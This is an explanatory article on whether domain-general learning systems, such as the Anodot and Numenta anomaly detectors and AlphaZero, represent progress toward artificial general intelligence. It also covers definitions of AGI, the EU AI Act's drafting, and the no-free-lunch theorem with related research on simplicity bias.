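# Whether domain-general learning systems count as progress toward artificial general intelligence

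## General learning, narrow skill and artificial general intelligence

A domain-general learner is a learning procedure that engineers can apply in many fields without redesigning it for each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, including the ability to learn new kinds of task, though definitions differ. Whether a domain-general learner's success is a step toward AGI depends on what is general about the learner, but the shared word "general" makes it easy to assume that any success is.

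An anomaly detector, a program that learns what is normal in some data and flags what departs from it, is a useful test case. Suppose a shop runs one on its hourly takings, and after a few weeks it flags an afternoon when the card terminal failed and sales fell to almost nothing. A hospital runs a second copy of the same code on the recording of a patient's heartbeat, and that copy flags a run of beats that came too early. In one sense, the detector is more general than a chess program, which only plays chess.

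The example is invented, but real projects have the same aim. Yissum, which markets the Hebrew University's inventions, offers a single detection method for card fraud, network intrusions, failing industrial machines and medical diagnosis. Hoshen and Bergman's *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* presents a method for "broad data types" and reports strong results on datasets from several domains.

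### Domains, tasks and data without meaning

A domain is a field of data or tasks with its own regularities, such as heart recordings, chess or web sales. For example, web sales climb before holidays, and a resting heart beats about once a second. A task is what a system has to do with the data, and one domain can include many tasks. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, point out that the same source of data can give rise to different tasks. A hospital might use one set of heart recordings to flag abnormal beats, identify the disease behind them, or estimate the risk of a heart attack within the year.

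Breadth of domains is therefore separate from breadth of tasks, and the detector has only the first. It flags unusual sales and unusual heartbeats, but it cannot name the disease or suggest what the shop should do about its terminal. A system is narrow if its competence is confined to one task or domain. By that definition, the chess program is narrow in both task and domain. The detector is also narrow because it does only one task, even though people want that task done in almost every domain.

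The detector can be used in different domains because it is data-agnostic, meaning that it processes data without any information about what they represent. Writing in Forbes, the journalist Dan Woods called one commercial detector "more of a general AI product" for this reason. Anodot, which makes the detector, quotes the passage in *Is General Purpose AI Possible?* Woods also stated plainly that the product does not understand the meaning of its users' data.

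Being data-agnostic is an odd basis for comparing a detector with human intelligence. A shop manager who sees takings collapse will ask whether it was a public holiday, the street was closed or the payment terminal was down. The manager is competent because they know what the numbers are about. The detector can be applied widely because it uses none of this knowledge, so a person has to supply it before anyone can act on an alert. Being data-agnostic is an engineering advantage, since nobody has to write a new program for each customer. But it allows a system to be installed in more places without adding to what the system can do in any of them.

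### The learning procedure and the trained system

Calling a learner general is ambiguous in a second way, because "learner" can mean either a learning procedure or the trained system it produces. The procedure repeatedly uses data to adjust a system's internal numbers. It may be general even if every system it produces is narrow.

Board games provide the clearest example. Strong chess programs used to depend on decades of chess-specific work. Stockfish, a champion program, scored positions using hand-designed features such as king safety and pawn structure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) replaced all of this with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure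 uses these outputs to explore likely continuations and pick a move. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and training then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The network starts from random numbers, and the program starts with no knowledge of the game except its rules.

DeepMind ran this procedure on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using the same network design and almost the same settings for each game. With about 5,000 specialised processors generating practice games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and the leading shogi program in under two. The fully trained chess version then played a hundred-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

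As a procedure, AlphaZero was more general than Stockfish, but the researchers trained a separate instance for each of its three games. The instance that played superhuman chess could not play Go at all, since even the layout of its inputs followed the rules of chess. The statement "AlphaZero plays three games" therefore describes the training procedure.

The anomaly detector has the same structure. The copy in the shop has learned a pattern of takings, and the one in the ward has learned a heartbeat. If they were swapped, both would be useless until retrained. Triguero and colleagues describe it as ordinary practice in machine learning for experts to apply one technique to many datasets, changing the settings slightly and training it each time on sufficient data, without using anything learned on the other tasks. They classify such work as fixed-purpose AI, their term for narrow systems.

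A system that can be retrained for many different tasks differs from a single trained system that can already do many tasks. The language models behind today's chatbots are of the second kind. They are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code, all with the same set of learned numbers. A practical way to tell the two kinds apart is to give a system a new task and see whether it needs retraining first. Triguero and colleagues draw a related distinction among systems that already handle several tasks. A closed-world system handles a fixed list of tasks, and its makers must retrain the whole system to add a new one. An open-world system has to use its earlier learning to adapt to tasks that nobody foresaw, often with little data.

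The learning procedure counts too, not only the trained system it produces. People are not born knowing chess, and we are impressed by their capacity to learn it. *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence* (2018) goes further and treats general intelligence as the algorithm that discovers and builds narrow, efficient solutions. On that view, a procedure that produces good specialized systems is the right place to look for general intelligence.

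In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X is itself acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. When a human plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence because the player must have used it to acquire the skill. We can't make that inference about a machine that reached the same skill by another route. Chollet also distinguishes the process of intelligence from the artifacts it produces, such as a hand-built chess program, which displays the intelligence of its programmers.

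AlphaZero automated some of the programmers' work. For each game, people still wrote down the rules, chose how to encode the board and started a new training run. With the detector, people decide which data stream to monitor and how to respond to alerts. How much a general procedure deserves to be called intelligent depends partly on how much of this work its users still do.

The detector's training procedure covers more domains than any chess program, including AlphaZero. But each trained detector is about as narrow as a trained chess player, because each can do only one kind of task.

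### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. The paper discusses how new technologies might upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. These systems mattered to Gubrud because machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle in place of people would remove the limit that human labour sets on war.

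The term later came up again independently. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates it to 2001. Goertzel disliked the rival term, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

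The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, covers systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to handle problems they knew nothing about when they were built. Learning new kinds of task was therefore part of the idea early on. Goertzel still had doubts about the word "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Generality comes in degrees, and a detector can be more general than a chess program but still far less general than a person.

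Since then, the term has taken on other meanings. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", which focuses on jobs and doesn't directly mention learning. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that definition as one of many and argue that the definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever proposes them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that people have also come to use the term for superhuman ability. Musser notes that level of ability is separate from generality, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

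By September 2026, prominent people were saying that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said so after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement included a definition, test or threshold.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. It did not hold under three others, and the economic one could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from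 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date. The disagreement among the definitions is the more lasting result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive to differences about what it is.

### General-purpose is not generally intelligent

Claims about anomaly detectors confuse two uses of "general" that the July 2026 essay *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* distinguishes. The first describes general purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg wrote about in 1995. These technologies spread through many industries and prompt further inventions there. The test is how widely people can apply them, so electricity qualifies without being intelligent. The second use describes general intelligence,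 where the test is whether a machine matches human cognition in its ability to learn and understand across domains.

A spreadsheet and a good anomaly detector are both general-purpose in the economists' sense. Woods's criteria for general-purpose AI were of this kind: it should solve problems in a wide variety of uses, suit people who do not understand the science, and connect easily to a business. A product could meet all three criteria without having any cognitive breadth.

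European lawmakers also had to decide which AI systems count as general-purpose. Triguero and colleagues reproduce a December 2022 draft of the European Union's AI Act that counted a system as general-purpose if its provider intended it for generally applicable functions, such as pattern detection. An anomaly detector would have qualified, since anomaly detection is a form of pattern detection. Critics objected that the wording would also cover simple image and speech recognisers. The final Act instead describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A detector that performs only one task does not fit that description, even if many industries buy it.

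The difference between a learning procedure and a trained system also complicated the drafting. One proposed definition covered any AI system that "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish" a range of tasks. A later proposal removed the reference to adaptation, on the ground that almost anything can be adapted, and gave the example of a language model specialised for translation, which cannot easily do anything else. Triguero and colleagues prefer to keep the wider wording for research purposes. None of these definitions depends on the concept of AGI, which Triguero and colleagues hold to a much higher standard, the autonomy of a human being.

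### Three senses of progress

The question is whether a learning procedure that works in many domains without redesign counts as progress toward a system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. The answer also depends on what "progress" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

People who call a learning system progress toward AGI may mean that it is a part AGI will need. Any machine that has to cope with the world would presumably have to notice unusual events, so an anomaly detector might qualify. A camera or a memory chip might qualify too. Even if a part is necessary, any number of others may still be missing.

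They may mean that the method will scale to AGI with more data, more computing power or modest changes. This is a much stronger claim. AlphaZero began as a procedure for Go, and its developers extended it to chess and shogi, which shows that a method can gain new domains. Neither this example nor applying the detector to more data streams would settle whether such a method will also extend to new kinds of task.

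Or they may mean that the system is evidence that should lead a well-informed person to expect AGI sooner. A system could be such evidence without being a part or an ancestor of AGI, for instance by showing that a problem everyone thought hard is easy. And a part that AGI will certainly need may have existed for decades, in which case it gives no new reason to expect AGI sooner.

A claim about a particular system is easiest to judge in a fixed order, since each answer limits the later ones. The first step is to establish what the system does and what people have claimed for it. The second is to identify its assumptions, because even a data-agnostic program is built for data of a certain shape. The third is to check its measured performance across domains. If that is good, the next question is whether the system shows transfer, which is improvement in one domain that results from learning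 in another. The next step is to choose a criterion for AGI, such as how efficiently a system learns new tasks or how wide a range of abilities it has. The last question is whether more generality by that criterion means AGI is closer.

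## How a general anomaly detector works and what has been claimed for it

Two commercial anomaly detectors have attracted claims about general AI. Both work on sales figures, server loads and many other measurements. Anodot, an Israeli company, achieved this breadth with a set of statistical models and a procedure for matching one to each data stream. Numenta, a Californian company, used a single learning algorithm that imitates the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain.

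According to Datanami's *Inside Anodot’s Anomaly Detection System for Time-Series Data*, when David Drai was chief technology officer of the ride-hailing company Gett, he used to scan its daily figures for anything odd, such as a drop in new registrations in Moscow. By the time the staff found the cause, it was usually too late to act. To automate the scanning, Drai founded Anodot in 2014 with Ira Cohen, a specialist in time series, and the engineer Shay Lang. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's hourly takings. Anodot calls each series a metric, and a large customer may have millions.

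### How Anodot learns what is normal

The simplest detector calculates the average of past values and their standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations of the average, so the detector can flag anything outside that range.

Most data do not follow that distribution. A person's temperature comes close, according to Anodot's *Ultimate Guide to Building a Machine Learning Anomaly Detection System Part 2*, but heart rate does not, because it settles at different levels during sleep, rest and exercise. A program that fits the wrong model to a metric will flag ordinary behaviour or miss real faults.

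*Real-time anomaly detection system for time series at scale* (Toledano, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) outlines the design that Anodot uses instead, and the company's white papers give more detail. Anodot keeps a set of model types. When a new metric arrives, the system classifies it to find the most suitable type, then fits a model of that type to the metric's own data. Cohen told Datanami that the product used about 30 algorithms, some of which serve only to select which others to use. The system has to be able to change a metric's model type later, because a smooth metric can develop steep peaks overnight and keep them.

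The model also has to allow for regular cycles. About 14% of the millions of metrics that Anodot had seen had a cycle, and of those, 70% had a daily pattern and 26% a weekly one. Assuming the wrong cycle leads to serious errors. If a metric repeats every seven hours, for example, a program that assumes a daily cycle will compare 8 a.m. with 8 a.m. the next day instead of 3 p.m. the same day.

Anodot finds the cycle in a series by autocorrelation, which measures how closely the series matches a copy of itself shifted by some interval. Hourly sales with a daily cycle match best at shifts of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and the spacing between these shifts gives the length of the cycle. Because testing every possible shift would take too long, Anodot patented a way to test only some of them, with wider gaps between the longer shifts. The system also runs the test on several filtered versions of the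 series, which helps it find a daily cycle inside a weekly one.

The system then checks each new reading as it arrives. If the reading is normal, the system uses it to update the model and then discards it. If anomalous readings had full weight, the model would soon treat a long fault as normal, and the system would flag the recovery. But the model can't ignore them completely, because it would never adjust to a lasting change, such as a share price that halves after a stock split. Anodot gives an anomalous reading a tiny weight, as though it were one of 1,000 data points, and raises the weight if the anomaly persists. A shop that started closing early would get alerts for the first few quiet evenings, and later the alerts would stop.

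### From deviations to incidents

A large business has far more anomalies than anyone can investigate, so Anodot scores each one from 0 to 100 according to how far and for how long the metric departed from normal. According to Anodot's *Ultimate Guide to Building a Machine Learning Anomaly Detection System Part 3*, the score is relative to earlier anomalies in the same metric. For example, a moderate dip in a shop's takings scores higher if the shop has never had a worse one.

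Anodot then groups anomalies that probably belong to one incident. If a shop's card terminal fails, card sales and total sales will both fall, and one alert is more useful than two. Anodot looks for metrics that have repeatedly become anomalous together, because among millions of metrics some are likely to do so once by chance but unlikely to do so several times. It finds these groups with a version of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for sorting documents into overlapping topics. Letting the groups overlap is useful because an app's response time might belong with the app's revenue in one incident and with a network fault in another.

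Anodot also compares the metrics' names and the shapes of their normal curves. Similar curves are weak evidence that metrics are related, because two unrelated apps with American users will be busy and quiet at the same hours. Users can also tell the system which metrics are related.

Anodot gives an example of a company with four million metrics, where the system found 158,000 anomalies in one week. About 910 of them scored 70 or more, and grouping reduced these to 147 incidents. These figures show how much the system filters out, but not how many of the 147 were real problems or how many real problems it discarded.

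### How Numenta's detector predicts the next reading

Numenta's method, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), learns to predict what comes next in a stream rather than choosing from a bank of models. It treats an unusual run of bad predictions as a sign that something has changed.

Numenta's *The Science of Anomaly Detection*, a white paper from 2015, describes the steps in HTM for IT, a product that monitored computer servers. An encoder first converts each reading and the time it was taken into a long string of zeros with only a few ones. Similar readings should produce strings that share many of their ones, so what the program learns about one reading also helps with others like it. Including the time lets the program learn that a load that is normal at noon is odd at midnight.

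HTM then learns which strings tend to follow which. The same value can lead to different predictions depending on the readings before it. HTM can also predict several continuations at once. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, the paper that introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, notes that this helps with sequences that branch.

When the next reading arrives, HTM compares it with the prediction. *Dynamic Selection of Virtual Machines for Application Servers in Cloud Environments* (2016) defines the error as the share of active columns (simulated groups of brain cells) that HTM failed to predict. If a reading activates 40 columns and HTM predicted 30 of them, the error is 10/40, or 0.25. The error ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a complete miss.

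A single large prediction error means little, because almost every stream is partly unpredictable. Numenta points out that even the best model might predict the next value correctly only 80% of the time. LIST Group's *Anomaly detection with HTM* explains that the HTM network does not model anomalies directly. HTM therefore needs another step to turn errors into alerts.

### The anomaly likelihood

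That step compares recent errors with the stream's usual errors. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) describes the method, and *Anomaly Detection in Cloud Components* (2020) gives the formulas in full. The program keeps a long history of errors and calculates their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. It also calculates m, the mean of only the most recent errors. The anomaly likelihood is

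L = 1 − Q((m − μ) / σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. When recent errors are much larger than usual, Q is close to 0 and L is close to 1. The program raises an alert if L is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the user chooses.

Suppose a server reports its load every five minutes. The program compares the 12 prediction errors from the last hour with the 6,048 from the last three weeks. The three-week errors have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08 on a steady server, and a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on a noisy one. With ε at 0.001, the program raises an alert when L is at least 0.999. The table shows what happens when some predictions in the last hour are completely wrong and the rest have the server's mean error.

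| Server | Complete misses in the last hour | m | (m − μ) / σ | L | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.175 | 0.94 | 0.83 | No |
| Steady | 3 | 0.325 | 2.81 | 0.9975 | No |
| Steady | 4 | 0.40 | 3.75 | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Noisy | 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | No |

Four bad predictions in an hour trigger an alert on the steady server but not on the noisy one, where they are common. The detector responds to a change in how predictable the stream is, whatever the stream measures. In one of Numenta's examples, a metric had always spiked irregularly, and the detector flagged the point at which the spikes became more frequent. A software error had caused the change, and engineers fixed it the next day.

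The likelihood calculation is not modeled on the brain. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* states that the technique is not specific to HTM, and any program that predicts the next reading could supply the prediction errors. Any special claim HTM has to generality must therefore rest on how it learns to predict.

### What Woods and Numenta claimed

In a Forbes article, Dan Woods asked whether Anodot had defined the principles of general-purpose AI. His criteria were breadth of use, ease of use and easy connection to a business. Woods was wary of general-purpose AI, and wrote that AI that is claimed to be good at everything is usually "not that good at anything". But Anodot interested him as a test of his criteria.

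Woods's argument, as Anodot summarises it, rests on the product being data-agnostic. The product finds the anomalies and shows which ones occurred together, and the user works out how they are related. Woods called this "the key to general purpose AI", because the system did not need a model of what the anomalies meant.

This is a sensible account of why one product can serve many businesses, but it makes Anodot general-purpose only in the economists' sense.

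Numenta made a bolder claim, about how intelligence works. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed that the neocortex has much the same structure and function throughout, even in regions that handle different senses. Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, built on this idea in *On Intelligence*. If one kind of tissue handles sight, hearing and touch, it may use the same learning method for each, and a program that copied the method could learn in any domain. Numenta called HTM "universal" for this reason, and listed vision, hearing, touch, movement, language and planning as things the neocortex learns by the same principles. The company used the same HTM code to monitor servers, share trading, the movement of vehicles and employees' use of computers.

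Christy Maver, Numenta's marketing director, went further in insideBIGDATA's *The Importance of Brain Theory in True Machine Intelligence*, describing HTM's algorithms as universal and needing no tuning, and predicting that AI built on neocortical theory would bring about "true machine intelligence".

Even if Mountcastle was right about the neocortex, the conclusion about HTM does not follow. Numenta described its algorithms as a simulation of "a small slice of the neocortex". Planning a journey uses many connected regions of the neocortex and the rest of the brain, and a slice may not have all the abilities of the whole. HTM is also a simplified copy. *Dynamic Selection of Virtual Machines for Application Servers in Cloud Environments* notes that HTM departs from the biology in several ways to keep the computation practical.

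Maver's article describes the brain as learning mainly through behaviour, and gives the example of a baby who crawls, touches and tastes. The anomaly detector receives a stream of readings but cannot act to find out more, so by Numenta's own theory it lacks an essential part of how brains learn.

The white paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no algorithm beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Numenta nevertheless expected HTM's performance on servers to carry over to other domains. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because real domains are only some of the possible problems, but establishing it requires measurements in each domain, not just an analogy to the brain.

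### "Any data" means time series

Woods wrote that Anodot could process any kind of data, "from structured to non-structured". On the same page, Anodot gives the narrower explanation that the product is data-agnostic because its algorithms look for anomalies in time series.

Restricting the detector to time series makes the problem manageable. Anodot's *Ultimate Guide to Building a Machine Learning Anomaly Detection System Part 1* shows a set of dog pictures in which the anomaly could be the sleeping dog, the one with very long fur or the one with balls in its mouth, and nothing in the pictures settles which it is. In a time series, the designers can give the program a definite target by defining an anomaly as an unexpected change in the pattern, though people may still disagree about particular cases.

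The detector can work in so many fields because time series are extremely common, but something else has to turn events into numbers first. A heart monitor converts the heartbeat into a series, and a till does the same for a shop's sales. The detector could flag a sudden rise in complaints per hour, but it could not read a complaint and notice that the customer was describing a fire risk. Similarly, HTM can take other kinds of input, such as vehicle positions, only after an encoder has converted them into strings of ones and zeros.

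Both systems also build a separate model for each stream, so an Anodot customer with four million metrics has four million models of what is normal. Anodot rejected using a single model of how all of a customer's metrics should behave together because such models are hard to run on more than a few hundred metrics, work poorly when the metrics behave differently from one another, and do not show which metric caused an alert. The grouping step learns which metrics tend to go wrong together, but it does not merge the models into a general understanding of the business.

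The two products differ in where their breadth comes from. Anodot's comes largely from its engineers, who chose the model types and wrote the procedure for selecting among them. Anodot estimated that even a rudimentary system would take at least 12 person-years to build. HTM relies on one learning algorithm, which Numenta claimed could learn any pattern, though it might need more data than a method that starts with a formula. If that claim were true, HTM would be the better example of a general learner, although it would still produce one model of one stream.

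### What the user supplies

Numenta's examples show that people still have much to do after an alert. On one server, the detector flagged a jump in processor use, which staff traced to a software update. On another, it flagged a slight break in a very regular pattern. Staff knew the server was a temporary test machine and decided not to investigate.

The most impressive case came in March 2014. Two models, one for processor use and one for data written to disk, flagged the same server at the same time, although a person looking at either graph would have seen nothing odd. An engineer had started some jobs by hand that the server normally started automatically. This was harmless, but Numenta noted that a similar alert could point to a security breach. The detector could report that the pattern was unusual, but could not distinguish an engineer's activity from an intruder's.

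Users also decide what is worth an alert. A company may want to hear about every small change in its revenue, but only about large changes in visitor numbers from a country where it does little business. Anodot gives users a slider for this because, in the words of its white paper, "the system has no knowledge of what the user cares about".

Anodot also uses some context. Its grouping step uses metric names, which may include the app, the country and the quantity measured. Anodot also uses data about outside events to adjust for their effects, and some feedback from users about which alerts were real. The part of the system that learns a metric's normal behaviour can ignore what the metric means, but the product is more useful when people supply some of that meaning.

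Part of the generality that Woods saw in Anodot therefore comes from its users. If a shop manager and a nurse swapped jobs, the detector would raise the same alerts, but neither would know how to respond to them. The detector and its users can together handle problems in many domains, but only because each domain has a user who understands it.

The detector's contribution is still considerable. No team could watch four million metrics by eye, and Drai could not keep up with far fewer at Gett. Anodot took over the work of spotting the drop in Moscow, but people still had to find out why registrations had dropped and decide what to do about it.

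### What became of both projects

Anodot became part of a more specialised product. In November 2025 Glassbox (2025), which sells software for analysing how customers use websites and apps, announced that it had bought the company. Glassbox planned to use Anodot's engine to detect changes in customers' behaviour, such as signs of frustration or a fall in completed purchases. Anodot's cloud-cost product is now called Umbrella. The detection service was still running in October 2026, when Pingoru's *Expired Certs* (2026) recorded an outage in its American cluster.

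Researchers also adopted HTM, helped by Numenta's release of an open-source version. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2021) used it to detect signs of trouble in cloud services, and *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) combined it with statistical tests to detect lasting changes in data. Both used HTM as a detector and did not extend it to new kinds of task.

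By late 2024 Numenta had moved on to promoting ways to make existing AI systems run faster, alongside a research effort called the Thousand Brains Project. In January 2025 it turned the project into an independent nonprofit under the neuroscientist Viviane Clay. The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor* reports that the nonprofit had seven other full-time employees, and that Hawkins would advise on research and sit on its board.

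The Thousand Brains Project still aims to build a new kind of AI on principles from the neocortex, but it does not treat the anomaly detector as a system that only needs to be scaled up. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins lists the principles behind its work. They include continuous learning, which HTM already had, as well as structured models of the world and sensorimotor learning, in which a system learns by moving and observing what changes.

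## Checking what a data-agnostic learner assumes

No learning system can start without assumptions, though descriptions of HTM and Anodot suggest that these two do. Numenta claimed that HTM could learn any pattern, and Woods praised Anodot for working without a model of what its data meant.

Suppose a shop has been busy on each of the last eight Saturdays. This record fits both the rule "Saturdays are busy" and the rule "Saturdays are busy for eight weeks and quiet after that", so we cannot tell from the data which is right. If a detector predicts a busy ninth Saturday, it does so because its designers made it carry a steady cycle forward. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that lead a learner to favor some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

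Even a data-agnostic program can make strong assumptions about how its numbers behave.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the best-known result on this subject. A simple version starts with a finite set of inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1. A learning algorithm is any rule that takes the labels of some inputs, the training set, and predicts the labels of the rest. Its error is the share of those predictions that are wrong. The theorem is that if every possible assignment of labels to the inputs is equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, one half.

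The following case adapts an example about bowls of oatmeal from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). A server has three on-off indicators: heavy processor use, heavy disk use and night-time. Engineers have investigated six of the eight possible combinations and found them all harmless. Each of the other two could be harmless (H) or a fault (F), which leaves four possibilities. The table gives the error of three learners in each.

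| True labels of the two new combinations | Guesses H, H | Guesses F, F | Guesses H, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| H, F | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| F, H | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| F, F | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first learner expects new cases to resemble those the engineers have already seen, and the second expects the opposite. Both score one half on average. This holds whatever the six known labels are, so the average is also one half over all 256 ways of labelling the eight combinations.

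Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that if all labellings are equally likely, the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones. On that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow.

The same thing happens when a program predicts the next item in a sequence, as HTM does. Three on-off readings can form eight histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that any prediction rule gets every reading right in exactly one of them and every reading wrong in exactly one other. Its error rate averages one half across those two histories, and also across the other six.

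Cross-validation is the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. An engineer hides part of the data, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all possible problems, this method does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm that predicts the hidden part worst.

Nobody recommends anti-cross-validation, and the No Free Lunch theorems give no reason to use it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that a learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and stresses that the theorems do not advocate treating all problems as equally likely. An engineer who prefers cross-validation is assuming something about the problems the learner will meet, though nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

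Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the equal weighting behind the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Learning is impossible in a world with that weighting, so all learners tie there. They keep a weaker result that does not need the weighting. Any learner that works from data alone, detectors included, does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

They also distinguish learners that take only data from learners that also take a model, which someone supplies for each application. Anodot is closer to the second kind, since its engineers supplied the types of model it chooses from. The theorem doesn't count against such a product, because the engineers' choice of models is the assumption the theorem requires.

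### Why a preference for simple patterns works so widely

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but argue that it matters little in practice. The theorem averages over all possible data, almost all of which are noise. Real data are far more orderly, so a single learner that prefers simple patterns may do well in many fields.

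They make "simple" precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to list them, which takes about a million bits. Switching programming languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data.

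Simple data are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short programs, and each program prints at most one string. Programs at least k bits shorter than the strings can therefore print at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of them. For k = 21, that is less than one string in a million.

Real data have structure. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, a common compression program, to compress a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the compressed file was 837 megabytes. For a set of recorded speech, the compressed sizes were 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Both datasets compressed better in their original order because shuffling destroyed structure that bzip2 could use.

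They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance on it. A classifier that does beat chance on a large dataset can be used to compress the dataset's labels, so a program can compress any data it can learn from.

#### Image networks applied to tables

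In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, on tables of data about subjects such as clicks and airline delays. These networks look for the same small patterns all over an image and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The researchers turned each row of a table into a small image with one pixel for each feature, so neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. The networks still predicted well, even though the main assumption behind their design was false for this data.

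To explain this, the researchers calculated how much worse a network could do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is no more than

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the size in bits of the compressed network and n is the number of training examples. For instance, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits has a gap of at most 12 percentage points. For one that compresses to 20,000 bits, the limit is 37 points. The trained networks compressed so well that this kind of limit accounted for most of their measured performance.

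The experiment is good evidence that an assumption about simplicity can hold in fields where an assumption about images fails. It does not show that an image network is the best choice for a table. The researchers also trained a new network for each table, so it is the training procedure that applies broadly, as with AlphaZero and the anomaly detector.

#### Language models and number sequences

Goldblum and colleagues then looked for the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic rules and measured the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. One rule multiplies a number's position, counting from zero, by the position plus two, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest rule for a sequence got longer, and the larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

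GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers tested an earlier model, GPT-2, with its internal numbers still at their random starting values. In sequences of ten symbols, the untrained networks produced simple repetitions far more often than complex sequences. In sequences of 100 symbols, their bias toward simplicity was tiny on average. Mean complexity was 98.4 for purely random sequences, 98.0 for those from untrained networks, and 46.3 for those from the largest trained network. Nearly all of the preference in the longer sequences therefore came from training.

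#### One learner for small and large datasets

Engineers often choose a small network when they have few examples and a large one when they have many. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, the combination got 81.1% right, the same as the large network alone. On the smaller CIFAR-10 it got 93.9%, about the same as the small network. On CIFAR-100 it got 72.0%, three points below the small network but far above the large one's 48.1%.

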